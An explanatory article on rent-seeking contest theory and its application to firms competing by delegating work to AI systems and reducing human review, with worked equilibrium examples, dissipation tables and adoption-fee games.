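# Rent-seeking contests and AI delegation: when competition uses up the gains

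## What is a rent-seeking contest, and how does it describe AI delegation?

A rent-seeking contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources to win a prize whose size does not depend on their spending. Economists use "rent" for a gain beyond what an ordinary competitive market would yield, such as the profit of a protected monopoly or the value of a scarce import licence. No rival gets back what it spent, whether it wins or loses. The American economist Gordon Tullock began the theory in 1967, and others have since applied it to lobbying, lawsuits, patents and war. The theory's central question is how much of the prize's value the rivals use up by competing for it.

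AI delegation means handing AI systems decisions or tasks that people used to carry out or check. One reason to do it is to act faster than a rival. But if both rivals speed up and the thing they compete for stays the same size, their efforts cancel out, and neither gets back what it gave up to go faster. Economists have published few models that treat AI delegation as a contest of this kind, so describing it this way means deriving much from the standard theory.

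### Two firms and one contract

Suppose that firms A and B compete for a contract worth 100 to the winner, after the cost of doing the work. Each spends money preparing a bid, building a demonstration and answering the client's questions, and the loser gets none of that money back. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, gives competition for a contract as one of its standard examples. It lists what any such model needs: a set of rivals, the actions open to them, a prize, a cost for each action, and a rule that turns actions into chances of winning.

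Call the prize V, so that V = 100. A firm's effort, x, is whatever improves its chance of winning. Its outlay is what the effort costs it: cx, if each unit of effort costs c. The rule that connects efforts to chances is the contest success function, and the most widely used version comes from a paper that Tullock published in 1980:

p_i = x_i^r / Σ_j x_j^r

Here p_i is firm i's chance of winning, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the rivals. If nobody makes any effort, each firm has an equal chance. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. When r = 1, the rule works like a raffle. Charles Rowley describes it this way in his introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), where people buy as many tickets as they like and someone draws the winning ticket from a hat. If A puts in 30 units of effort and B puts in 10, A holds three quarters of the tickets and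 has a 75% chance of winning. With r = 2, the same efforts give A a 90% chance. With r = 0, effort makes no difference and each firm has a 50% chance. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort is certain to win and no firm recovers its effort.

Under this rule, the rivals' chances of winning depend only on the ratio of their efforts. If A goes from 30 to 60 and B from 10 to 20, their chances don't change, but their total effort doubles. Corchón reports a proof by Stergios Skaperdas that this form follows from six conditions. Most are mild, such as the condition that more effort raises a rival's own chance and lowers the others', or that measuring effort in minutes instead of hours makes no difference. Corchón finds one condition debatable, which is that when a rival drops out, the relative chances of those who remain stay the same. He constructs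 a three-team league in which two of the teams are equally likely to finish first, yet one of them would be certain to win if the third team stayed away. Something similar could be true of firms with different strengths, so the rule is only a convenient approximation when there are three or more rivals.

One can also read p_i as a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning all of it, which suits a market that several firms divide. Hillman and Long (2017) point out in *Rent Seeking* that the two readings are equivalent for a firm that cares only about its average gain, but not for one that dislikes risk.

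To see how much the firms will spend, let r = 1 and c = 1, and suppose again that A puts in 30 and B puts in 10. A expects to gain 75 − 30 = 45, and B expects 25 − 10 = 15. If B raises its effort to 25 while A stays at 30, B's chance of winning rises to about 45% and its expected gain to about 20. The original efforts are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of efforts from which no rival can gain by changing its own effort alone. In this contest, the equilibrium is for each firm to put in 25. Each then wins half the time and expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. If one firm moved up to 30 or down to 20, its expected gain would fall to a little over 24.

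The dissipation rate is the rivals' total outlay divided by the value of the prize, here 50/100, or 50%. Dissipation is full when total outlay equals the prize and partial when it is less. If outlay exceeds the prize, economists call it over-dissipation. Both firms would be better off if each spent 1, since each would still win half the time and would expect 49 instead of 25. But if A spends only 1, B can spend 9, win nine times in ten and expect 81. So neither firm can safely spend less unless it can count on the other to do the same.

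### Where the idea came from

Before Tullock, economists measured the harm of a monopoly by the trade lost when customers who would have bought at the competitive price did not buy at the higher one. They left out the monopolist's extra profit because it merely moved from customers to owners. By this measure, the harm looked tiny. Arnold Harberger estimated in 1954 that monopoly cost the United States about 0.1% of its gross national product. Tullock began *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) with the puzzle that study after study had found very small costs for practices economists normally deplored.

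Tullock's solution was to ask what the monopolist had paid to become one. Looking back on the argument in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) gave the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if it first spent $99 on forcing its competitors out. The firm would make the investment, and proper accounts would show a profit of $1. An economist who looked only at those accounts would conclude that the monopoly hardly mattered.

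Tullock included theft in his 1967 paper because it separates the transfer of money from the resources used to pursue it, which are harder to tell apart in a monopoly. Hillman and Long explain that when a thief takes money, the money changes owner and total income stays the same. The loss comes from the time and resources that would-be thieves put into planning before anyone knows which of them will succeed, and from what victims spend on protection. Tullock (1971), in *The Cost of Transfers*, extended the point to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war. By Tullock's account, three journals rejected the 1967 paper, two because they thought it was wrong and one because it thought the ideas were already well known.

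The term "rent-seeking" comes from Krueger's 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, which studied import licences in India and Turkey. One of her cases resembles a technology race. Where a government gave out licences in proportion to each firm's production capacity, a firm could have good reason to build more plant, even while its existing plant stood partly idle, to claim a larger share of a fixed number of licences. She estimated that rents were worth 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. In her model, people keep entering the competition until it pays no better than ordinary work, and the cost of the competition then equals the value of the rents.

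Posner's working paper *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974, published in final form in 1975) reached the same result from two assumptions. Anyone may compete to become a monopolist, which drives the expected profit to zero, and the cost of competing stays constant as more resources go into it. In his example, ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000, for a total of $1 million. If the prize were 100, each would spend 10. Posner added that nine tenths of this spending appears in the losers' accounts, which would explain why so few people had noticed it.

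Neither Krueger nor Tullock measured how much rivals actually spent. Henderson, in an encyclopedia entry on rent seeking, notes that Krueger did not estimate what percentage of the rents went into pursuing them, and that Tullock himself later thought, tentatively, that such spending in democracies was not very large. Full dissipation was an assumption that rested on free entry. The two firms in the example above face no newcomers, and together they keep half of the prize. In the contest models that followed Tullock's 1980 paper, the dissipation rate is calculated from the number of rivals, the decisiveness of the contest and the rivals' costs.

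### AI delegation in contest terms

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known version of the worry that competition will force firms to delegate to AI. It argues that as AI systems come to make better and faster decisions, companies that maintain strict human oversight will fall behind those willing to cede substantial control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. It also argues that decision-makers who resist this pressure will eventually be replaced by others who don't.

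This argument gives the direction of the pressure to delegate, but not how much of the gain is lost. The pressure would point the same way whether firms used up 5% or 95% of what they compete for. A contest model measures this share, called the dissipation rate. The model covers less ground than Kulveit and colleagues do, since their main concern is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which the dissipation rate does not measure.

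The following application of contest theory to AI delegation is derived from the standard theory and is not a published finding. Let A and B be software contractors who both use AI systems to win the contract worth 100. Effort is then effective speed or volume, meaning how quickly a firm answers the client, how many versions it can test, and how much working software it can show by the deadline. Output that the client has to throw away doesn't count, because it does not improve a firm's chances of winning. A firm can raise its effort by buying more computing power or by giving its AI systems more autonomy, so that they act without waiting for a person to approve each step.

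A firm's outlay has three parts. The firm pays for compute and for the integration work that connects the AI systems to its data, tools and procedures. It also takes on an expected loss when it reduces human review. If less review adds a 1% chance of a mistake that would cost the firm 500, its outlay rises by 5, even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

The prize may be a contract, a position in a market or, between states, a strategic advantage. Contracts are the easiest to value, and the assumption that the prize has a fixed size is most plausible for them. Decisiveness, r, depends on how the winner is determined. If a client weighs price, references and personal trust, a slightly faster bidder has only a slightly better chance, so r is low. In a financial market where the first order to arrive takes the trade, a tiny lead is enough to win, so r is very high.

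The contest model fits AI delegation less closely in its treatment of effort, because it assumes that the results don't depend on the units used to measure it. Corchón remarks that this assumption is harmless when effort means hours or money, but its meaning is less clear when effort means attention or quality of work. Much of what human review contributes is attention and quality, so a model that represents effort as a single number handles judgement rather badly, though it handles speed and volume well.

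### Outlay, transfers and social loss

Private outlay, transfers, and social loss are easy to confuse in such a contest. Private outlay is what the rivals give up. Some of it may be transfers, which are payments that make one party poorer and another richer by the same amount. Social loss is the resources used up plus the harm done, whoever bears them.

Posner's discussion of television licences shows why it matters whether spending transfers money or uses up resources. The American regulator awarded licences through formal hearings, in which each applicant spent money to prove it would serve the public best. If two applicants for a licence worth 100 each spend 25 on lawyers and witnesses, 50 is used up. If the government auctions the licence instead and the winner pays 90, the winner keeps a gain of 10 and the public receives 90. Private spending is higher under the auction, but almost nothing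 is wasted. Transfers can still cause waste indirectly. Krueger and Posner both observed that bribes, which look like pure transfers, lead people to compete for the official posts where they can collect them.

In AI delegation, private outlay can be higher or lower than the social loss. Suppose, for illustration, that in the equilibrium where A and B each have an outlay of 25, each firm pays 12 for compute and 8 for integration work, and bears 5 in expected harm from thinner review. Of the 12 for compute, 4 is the supplier's profit above the real cost of chips, power and labour. Each firm's thinner review creates an expected harm of 20, but the firm's share, s, is only a quarter, so the other 15 falls on its client and the public.

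| | Private outlay | Part that changes hands | Social loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Integration work | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Expected harm from thinner review | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| One firm | 25 | 4 | 36 |
| Both firms | 50 | 8 | 72 |

The dissipation rate is 50%, but society loses 72. The supplier's profit reduces the social loss relative to the firms' outlay of 50, but the harm to outsiders increases it by more. If each firm had kept its review intact and spent that 5 on more compute, with the supplier's profit still at 4, the social loss would have been 42, less than the firms laid out. If a court makes a firm compensate its client for damage, the total doesn't change, because the payment is a transfer and the damage still counts once.

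The table also assumes that the client receives the same service however hard the firms compete. Tullock resisted applying his idea to competition in general. In an essay reprinted in *The Rent-Seeking Society*, he wrote that rival soap makers spend a good deal on sales efforts that partly cancel out, but that their rivalry also improves the soap a little, and he declined to call it rent seeking. He was more troubled by patent races, in which several laboratories run the same experiments in secret and only one gets the patent. AI spending can both improve the service and duplicate rivals' work. Suppose that half of each firm's integration work, 4 out of 8, would improve the client's service by as much as it cost. The winner's 4 would then be a useful investment, reducing the social loss from 72 to 68, but the loser's 4 would still be wasted.

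## How much of a fixed prize do equal rivals spend?

In the contest between A and B, each firm spent 25, so together they spent half the prize. That result assumes that there are only two firms and that the contest works like a raffle, with r = 1. More rivals or a more decisive contest will raise the total, and the standard formula soon gives totals larger than the prize. Economists argued for more than a decade over whether rivals who calculate correctly could really spend that much.

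### The equilibrium outlay

Suppose that n identical firms compete for a prize V. Each pays c per unit of effort and cares only about its average gain. (Firms that differ from one another usually spend less in total.) Firm i's expected gain is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its outlay:

V · x_i^r / Σ_j x_j^r − c·x_i

The firm chooses x_i and takes the other firms' efforts as given. At its best choice, a little more effort must bring in exactly as much as it costs, since otherwise the firm could gain by doing slightly more or slightly less. Setting the derivative of the expected gain to zero expresses this as the first-order condition:

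V · r·x_i^(r−1) · Σ_{j≠i} x_j^r / (Σ_j x_j^r)² = c

Because the firms are identical, it makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which they all make the same effort, x. The sum over all firms is then n·x^r, and the sum over firm i's rivals is (n−1)·x^r. Most of the powers of x cancel, which leaves V·r(n−1)/(n²x) = c. Multiplying both sides by x gives each firm's outlay, and multiplying by n gives the total:

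Outlay per rival: cx = r(n−1)V/n²

Total outlay: r(n−1)V/n

Dissipation rate: r(n−1)/n

One can reach the same answer for two firms without calculus. If A and B start out equal and A raises its effort by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about r/4 of a percentage point. With a prize of 100, that is worth 0.25r to A. The extra effort costs A 1% of its outlay, so gain and cost balance when A's outlay is 25r. This outlay does not depend on c, the cost per unit of effort, so it stays the same when AI makes effort cheaper.

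Corchón gives the same formula for values of r up to 1 and proves that no other equilibrium exists in this range. With V = 100 and r = 1, the formula gives the 25 that A and B each spent. With ten firms, each spends 9, for a total of 90, and expects to gain 1 instead of 25. Each firm spends less when it has more rivals because its chance of winning is smaller, but total spending rises because the number of firms grows faster than each firm's spending falls.

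As n grows, the total approaches rV. At r = 1, a large number of rivals uses up nearly the whole prize. At r = 0.5, even a large number uses up no more than half of it, because extra effort raises a firm's chance of winning so little. At r = 2, just two firms use up the whole prize. Each spends 50, wins half the time, and on average gains nothing.

### Where the formula fails

After paying its outlay, each firm expects to gain V[n − r(n−1)]/n². This is negative whenever r is greater than n/(n−1), which is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. With two firms, r = 3 and a prize of 100, the formula gives an outlay of 75 each, or 150 in total. Each firm would win the prize half the time and lose 25 on average. Either would do better to spend nothing, so these outlays are not an equilibrium.

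The first-order condition misses this because it compares only small changes. If B spends 75, A loses 25 on average by spending 75, and very slightly more by spending 74 or 76. So 75 is A's best choice among similar amounts, but spending nothing is better. The problem doesn't arise when r is 1 or less, because each additional unit of effort raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. When r is well above 1, the first few units raise it very little, so a firm has to spend heavily or stay out.

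With two firms and r above 2, no pair of fixed outlays is stable. If A stayed out, B could win with a trivial outlay, but then A could re-enter and outspend B cheaply. An equilibrium in mixed strategies replaces the formula. Each firm picks its outlay at random, with probabilities that leave its rival no way to do better on average.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that a symmetric equilibrium of this kind exists and that the expected total outlay does not exceed the prize in any equilibrium, symmetric or not. This limit holds because no firm's expected gain can be negative, since it could always spend nothing and gain nothing. One of the firms wins the prize, so their expected gains add up to 100 minus their expected total outlay, and that outlay can therefore be at most 100. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1999), in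 *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, noted that their method of proof also works for more than two rivals, once r is above n/(n−1).

*From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) combines several earlier results to show how close equal rivals come to the ceiling, however many there are. In the symmetric equilibrium, each rival's expected gain follows the formula until r reaches n/(n−1), and is zero from there on. The dissipation rate is therefore the smaller of r(n−1)/n and 1. The table gives the expected total outlay for a prize of 100, with the formula's figure in brackets where the formula fails.

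| Decisiveness (r) | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | 5 rivals | 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 33 | 40 | 45 |
| 1 | 50 | 67 | 80 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 100 | 100 (120) | 100 (135) |
| 2 | 100 | 100 (133) | 100 (160) | 100 (180) |
| 3 | 100 (150) | 100 (200) | 100 (240) | 100 (270) |

These figures assume that all rivals behave alike, but they may not when r is between 1 and 2 and there are more than two rivals. At r = 1.5, for example, three firms could each spend 33 and use up the whole prize. In another equilibrium, two firms spend 37.5 each and the third stays out, because any amount it spent would exceed its expected winnings. The total is then 75, and each active firm expects to gain 12.5.

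### The all-pay auction

As r grows without limit, the highest outlay becomes certain to win. Hillman and Samet (1987) worked out this all-pay auction for equal rivals in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*. Suppose the client awards the contract to whichever of A and B shows more working software by the deadline, and each unit of software costs the same to produce.

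Hillman and Samet first show that fixed outlays cannot be an equilibrium. A firm that spends something, but less than the highest outlay, is sure to lose and would do better to spend nothing. If only one firm spends anything, it can spend a little less and still win. If several firms tie for the highest outlay, any of them can win outright by spending slightly more. If no firm spends anything, any firm can win by spending a tiny amount.

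In the equilibrium for two firms, each firm spends a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Suppose B does this and A is deciding how much to spend. If A spends 30, it has a 30% chance of beating B, so it expects to win 30, which is what it spent. If A spends 80, it expects to win 80. Every choice gives A an average net gain of zero, so A has no reason to stop choosing at random. On average, each firm spends 50 and together they spend 100.

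With n rivals, a firm spends no more than y with probability (y/V)^(1/(n−1)), so small outlays become more common as the number of rivals rises. With three firms, each spends less than 25 half the time and averages 33. With ten, each spends less than 0.2 half the time but more than 50 about one time in fourteen, and averages 10. In an all-pay auction, the expected total is 100 however many firms there are, even if some stay out, as long as at least two compete. In a raffle, the total rises from 50 with two firms to 90 with ten.

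The total falls somewhat if firms cannot make very small outlays. Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth 100, and each must spend at least 20 to compete. Hillman and Samet's formulas imply that each firm stays out 20% of the time. Both stay out 4% of the time, and the client then awards no contract. The expected total outlay is 96, which is also the average value of the prize awarded. With very many firms, it falls to 80.

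### Posner's full dissipation and Tullock's over-dissipation

Krueger and Posner concluded that rivals spend the full value of the prize, or one dollar for every dollar captured, as Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985) put it in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*. Hillman and Samet point out that if this were generally true, an economist could work out the loss from the value of the prize alone, without hard-to-find information on what each rival spent.

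In Tullock's 1980 paper, *Efficient Rent Seeking*, total spending depended instead on the number of rivals and the decisiveness of the contest, so a few rivals might spend far less than the prize was worth. The paper also included numerical examples in which rivals spent more than the prize was worth, like the bracketed figures in the table above. According to Hillman and Samet, Tullock himself observed that these outcomes were inconsistent with an equilibrium. The idea that rivals might regularly spend more than they stood to win nevertheless came from these examples.

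Posner also assumed free entry. Hillman and Samet cite a 1985 critique by Franklin Fisher, who objected that many contests are not open to everyone. Connections, special knowledge or an established position may limit the number of rivals. Hillman and Samet's own paper partly answers this objection, because it finds full dissipation with as few as two rivals. But this result holds only where the highest outlay takes the whole prize. They distinguish such contests from political decisions that end in compromise, where each side gets something according to its influence.

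Tullock's over-dissipation cannot happen on average if rivals can spend nothing without losing anything. Tullock was right that a few rivals in a contest that is not very decisive leave part of the prize unspent. Posner's full dissipation requires either a contest that is decisive enough or free entry.

Over-dissipation can still happen in a single contest. In the two-firm all-pay auction for a prize of 100, A might choose 70 and B 60, for a total of 130. A wins and gains 30, while B loses 60. Baye and colleagues showed in 1999 that the total exceeds the prize exactly half the time with two rivals, and about 44% of the time when the number of rivals is very large. The two-firm figure follows from the uniform distribution, which makes a total of 100 + t as likely as a total of 100 − t. The two firms' total averages 133 when it exceeds the prize and 67 when it doesn't.

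A single contest in which rivals together spent more than the prize was worth is therefore no evidence that they miscalculated. An observer would need the average over many similar contests. A single firm that spent more than 100 on its own would be stronger evidence, because no firm does that in the equilibrium of an all-pay auction. Hillman and Samet note that it can happen in a war of attrition, where the firm that holds out longest wins and pays only what it took to outlast the last rival. Even there, equal rivals spend the value of the prize in total, on average.

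The ceiling depends on a firm being able to walk away without loss. Hillman and Samet mention work by Elie Appelbaum and Eliakim Katz in which the losers have to pay for the winner's prize. Over-dissipation does occur there, because rivals spend to avoid a loss as well as to make a gain. Suppose the winner of a contest between A and B gains 100 and the loser forfeits existing business worth 50, so the difference between winning and losing is 150. At r = 2, each firm spends 75, and the total of 150 is 1.5 times the prize. Each firm loses 50 on average, the same as it would lose by not competing. An established firm that delegates to AI because it fears losing its present customers may likewise have more at stake than the new business on offer.

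The ceiling also requires rivals to judge their chances correctly. If three equal firms each believe they have a 40% chance of winning a prize of 100, these chances add up to 120%, and the firms could together spend up to 120 without any of them expecting a loss. Sekeris (2024), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, finds that overconfidence can push total effort above the value of the prize when there are more than two rivals, and that it also draws more rivals into the contest. With only two rivals, both make less effort if either becomes more overconfident. Dickson mentions another explanation in the literature for spending more than the prize is worth, which is that some contestants like risk and will accept an average loss for the chance of a large win.

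### Free entry

So far, the number of rivals has been fixed. Suppose instead that anyone may enter, as Krueger and Posner assumed. Suppose also that r = 1 and that each firm must pay an entry cost, F, before it can compete, perhaps to qualify as a bidder and learn the client's systems. Paying F does not improve a firm's chance against the others that have paid it.

Once n firms are in, each expects to gain V/n² from the contest. Further firms will enter as long as this is more than F, so entry stops when V/n² = F, or

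n = √(V/F)

The firms then spend a total of V(1 − 1/n) on effort, which equals V − √(VF). Their entry costs are nF, which equals √(VF). The two add up to exactly V, whatever the value of F.

| Entry cost per firm (F) | Number of firms | Total outlay on effort | Total entry costs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 95 | 5 | 100 |

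The standard theory therefore implies that cheaper entry saves nothing overall, though this is a derivation, not a published finding about AI. If AI tools that draft bids and build prototypes cut the cost of entering from 4 to 1, five more firms join. Total entry costs fall by 10, but total spending on effort rises by 10. This assumes that the entry cost, F, uses up resources rather than transferring money to someone else.

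Corchón derives the number of rivals when people choose between entering a contest and doing productive work. The earnings they give up by entering replace F, and with r = 1 his formula reduces to the one above. Fewer people enter the contest when productive work pays better.

Even without an entry cost, free entry can lead to full dissipation. Expected gains reach zero when r(n−1)/n = 1, or n = r/(r−1), which gives three rivals if r is 1.5 and five if r is 1.25. Higgins and colleagues credit a 1984 paper by Corcoran with finding that long-run total spending is then the same whatever the value of r, but add that this makes sense only for r between 1 and 2. At r = 1 or below, the expected gain shrinks as more rivals join but never reaches zero, and above 2 the equation would give fewer than two rivals.

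The formula √(V/F) rarely gives a whole number, and when few firms compete, rounding down can greatly change the total spent. If F is 12, two firms enter and each expects to gain 25 from the contest. A third firm would reduce that to about 11, less than its entry cost, so it stays out. The two firms' outlay of 50 and entry costs of 24 add up to 74, and the remaining 26 is profit. If F is 26, only one firm enters and it wins without making any effort, so the total spent is just its entry cost of 26.

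These savings depend on each firm knowing how many others have entered. Higgins and colleagues studied potential rivals who have to decide without knowing this, and so enter at random with some probability. On average, they again use up the full value of the prize. For example, if F is 26 and two firms have to decide at the same moment, each enters about 99% of the time. Both firms nearly always enter, and when they do, they spend 102 between them.

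Random entry can also bring in far too many firms at once. If F is 4 and ten firms enter instead of five, they spend 40 on entry and then 90 on effort, for a total of 130. Higgins and colleagues cite Frank Knight's example of the California gold rush, in which people overinvested because nobody could tell how many others would stake a claim.

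## If every rival adopts AI, who keeps the saving?

In the standard model, rivals keep none of the saving when AI lowers all their costs of effort by the same proportion. They spend the same amount on more effort, and their chances of winning don't change. A firm gains if it is the only one with AI, but its advantage gives the rival a reason to adopt too. If adoption costs money, both can end up worse off than they were without AI.

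### When everyone's costs fall together

Dividing the outlay per rival by c gives the effort that each rival makes in equilibrium:

x = r(n−1)V/(n²c)

Halving c therefore doubles x and leaves the outlay unchanged. In the raffle between A and B, each firm makes 25 units of effort when c = 1, 50 if AI cuts c to 0.5, and 250 if AI cuts it to 0.1. In all three cases, each firm spends 25 and expects to gain 25. Corchón's formula for the expected gain does not contain c either.

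We can treat each firm as choosing how much money to spend instead of how much effort to make. As long as both pay the same c, A's share of the total effort equals its share of the total spending. The same spending by both firms therefore gives each the same chance of winning before and after AI, so neither has a reason to change what it spends. This argument doesn't rely on the formula, so it also covers contests where the formula fails. In an all-pay auction, for example, equal rivals still spend 100 on average after c halves, but they get twice the effort for it. Similarly, a tax on each unit of effort would reduce effort but leave the rivals' spending, including the tax, unchanged.

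Hörtnagl, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2013), in *Heterogeneity in Rent-Seeking Contests with Multiple Stages*, tested this with students at the University of Innsbruck. Groups of four competed for a prize of 240 in two semi-finals and a final. Each match was a raffle between two students, and a ticket cost 1 in some sessions and 1.5 in others. The theory predicts total spending of 75% of the prize at either price. The students spent 127% of the prize when tickets cost 1 and 126% when they cost 1.5. The theory greatly underestimated spending, but its prediction that the ticket price wouldn't affect the total held up, at least for a cost difference much smaller than the ones AI might bring.

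### When only one firm has AI

Now let A pay c₁ per unit of effort and B pay c₂, with r = 1. The two first-order conditions are:

V·x₂/(x₁+x₂)² = c₁ and V·x₁/(x₁+x₂)² = c₂

Dividing one by the other gives c₁x₁ = c₂x₂. The two firms spend the same amount of money, but the firm with the lower cost gets more effort for it. Substituting this back into the conditions gives:

A's chance of winning: c₂/(c₁+c₂)

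Outlay of each firm: V·c₁c₂/(c₁+c₂)²

A's expected gain: V·[c₂/(c₁+c₂)]²

Hörtnagl and colleagues use these results for the final of their contest, and Corchón derives the chances of winning for any number of rivals. The table shows the results for a prize of 100.

| Cost per unit (A, B) | A's chance of winning | Outlay per firm | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
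| 0.5, 1 | 67% | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1, 1 | 91% | 8.3 | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If A alone halves its costs, it gains 19.4 and B loses 13.9. Total spending falls from 50 to 44.4, because B has less reason to compete and A needs to spend less to stay ahead. If A alone cuts its costs by 90%, total spending falls to 16.5. Total spending drops most when AI gives one firm a large lead, and it returns to 50 once the other firm catches up.

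People facing a lower-cost rival may not cut their spending as readily as the equilibrium assumes. When Hörtnagl and colleagues mixed students who paid 1 with students who paid 1.5, theory predicted slightly lower spending than among students with equal costs. Spending was higher, at 143% or 153% of the prize, depending on who met whom in the semi-finals. In the finals, low-cost students spent a little less against a high-cost opponent, but high-cost students spent more against a low-cost one. Earlier single-stage experiments found the predicted fall, so the result may be specific to contests with qualifying rounds. If a firm without AI also spent more against a rival with AI, the lone adopter would earn less than 44.4.

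### When adoption costs something

Suppose each firm can pay a fee, F, before the contest to cut its cost per unit from 1 to 0.5. The fee covers licences, integration and retraining, and each firm can see whether the other has paid it. The adoption game that follows is derived from the standard theory and is not a published finding about AI.

Before subtracting F, adopting raises A's expected gain by 19.4 (from 25 to 44.4) if B has not adopted, and by 13.9 (from 11.1 to 25) if B has. When F is below 13.9, each firm does better by adopting, whether or not the other does. Both then earn 25 − F, which is F less than they would have earned without AI. When F is between 13.9 and 19.4, only one firm adopts, and above 19.4 neither does.

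| Fee per adopter (F) | Who adopts | Expected gains after fees | Outlay on effort | Total fees | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | both | 20 and 20 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 13 | both | 12 and 12 | 50 | 26 | 76 |
| 16 | one | 28.4 and 11.1 | 44.4 | 16 | 60.4 |
| 20 | neither | 25 and 25 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With a fee of 16, each firm would like to be the only one that adopts. If they decide at the same time, each may adopt with 62% probability. Both then adopt 38% of the time, and each expects to gain only 16.4.

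The more AI reduces costs, the more both firms can lose by adopting it. If AI cuts the cost of effort from 1 to 0.1, a firm that holds out against an adopter sees its payoff fall from 25 to 0.8. It will therefore pay up to 24.2 to keep up, and both firms adopt at any fee below that. At a fee of 24, they spend 50 on effort and 48 on fees, or 98 out of a prize of 100. The fee at which both adopt can never exceed 25, because the second adopter only regains what it had before its rival adopted. The first adopter would pay up to 57.6 because adopting alone gives it a lead.

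With more than two rivals, a much smaller saving has the same effect. Corchón shows that a rival whose costs are too far above the others' makes no effort. With three firms, if AI halves the cost of effort, the only firm without it drops out and loses the 11.1 it used to earn. All three will therefore adopt AI at any fee below 11.1. At a fee just below that, they spend 67 on effort and almost 33 on fees, which uses up nearly the whole prize. With ten firms, a cost cut of one ninth is enough to drive out the last firm without AI.

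As the number of rivals grows, each firm can become keener to adopt and then less keen. If AI cuts the cost by only a tenth, the most a firm would pay to avoid being the only one without it is 2.6 with two firms, 2.9 with three and 2.7 with four. This fits Fu and Lu's finding in *Contest with pre-contest investment* (2009) that, when contestants can invest in their abilities beforehand, neither investment nor effort steadily rises or falls with the number of contestants.

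*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a similar dilemma with a different cause. A firm that automates keeps all its cost savings but bears only a fraction of the resulting fall in demand, which it shares with every other firm. If there are enough firms and nothing slows automation down, they all automate and all end up worse off. According to the paper, a non-binding agreement would not help, because each firm does better to automate even if the others hold back. The same is true of A and B when the fee is below 13.9, but their loss comes entirely from the fee, not from lost customers.

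Some of the saving may go to whoever sells the AI system. If AI halves the firms' costs and there is only one seller, it can charge each firm just under 13.9 and collect almost 27.8 in total. The seller can earn more by auctioning one exclusive licence, provided it can commit to not selling another. Each firm would bid up to 33.3, the difference between the 44.4 it would earn with the licence and the 11.1 it would earn if its rival had it, so the winner and the loser both end up with 11.1. Any part of the fee that is the seller's profit is only a transfer, but the firms still lose it. Competition between sellers would push the fee down towards the cost of supplying the system.

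### When the best effort always wins

The closest published model to this adoption game is Münster's *Contests with Investment* (2006), in which two equal rivals can invest to lower their costs before an all-pay auction. Münster cites a 1968 study of American government contracting to show that such early investment matters. The study found that a firm that first learned of an agency's interest from the formal request for proposals was usually too far behind to compete.

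In an all-pay auction, unlike in a raffle, the second adopter gets no return on its fee. Suppose again that AI cuts the cost of a unit of effort from 1 to 0.5. Without AI, B will never make more than 100 units of effort, because that would cost more than the prize is worth. If only A has adopted, it can match 100 units for 50, so it expects to gain 50 before the fee, and B expects nothing. If B adopts too, the two are equal again and both expect to gain nothing before the fee.

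Münster finds two kinds of outcome when the firms invest at the same time and can then see each other's investment. In the first, only one firm invests. With a fee of 16, the adopter keeps 34, and total spending is 66 instead of the 100 they would spend without AI. In the second, each firm decides at random whether to invest. With the same fee, Münster's formula implies that each adopts 68% of the time, and on average their combined spending equals the prize. Their spending also equals the prize on average if neither can see the other's investment, which may be realistic for software that a firm runs internally.

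Münster finds that a firm able to move first always invests enough to deter the other. *Investment and endogenous efficiency in a contest* (Clark, Kundu and Nilssen, 2025) extends the analysis to rivals who value the prize differently. At most one of them invests, but it may be the one who values the prize less, who then overtakes the original favourite. The chance to invest lowers expected effort in the contest. How likely universal adoption is therefore depends on how decisive the contest is. In the raffle, both firms adopt if the fee is low enough, but in an all-pay auction, a firm that sees its rival adopt has no reason to buy the same tool.

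### When effort means repeated attempts

AI systems often improve a firm's chances by trying many times and keeping the best result. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models this process. Each firm makes attempts of random quality and pays c for each one. It decides when to stop without seeing its rivals' attempts, and the firm with the best final result wins a fixed prize.

Suppose n firms compete for a prize V, each attempt costs c, and the number of attempts is unlimited. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm sets a standard that any one attempt has a chance of nc/V of meeting, and stops at the first attempt that meets it. If two firms compete for a prize of 100 and an attempt costs 1, each keeps trying until it gets a result in the top 2%. That takes 50 attempts on average, so each firm spends an average of 50. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to 0.5, each firm tries for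 the top 1%, makes an average of 100 attempts and still spends 50. Average total spending equals the prize for any cost per attempt and any number of firms, as long as nc is less than V.

A result that only just meets the standard will lose to anything a rival submits, so stopping there is worth nothing. At that point the firm must be indifferent between stopping and trying again, so trying again is also worth nothing on average, which is why the firms keep nothing.

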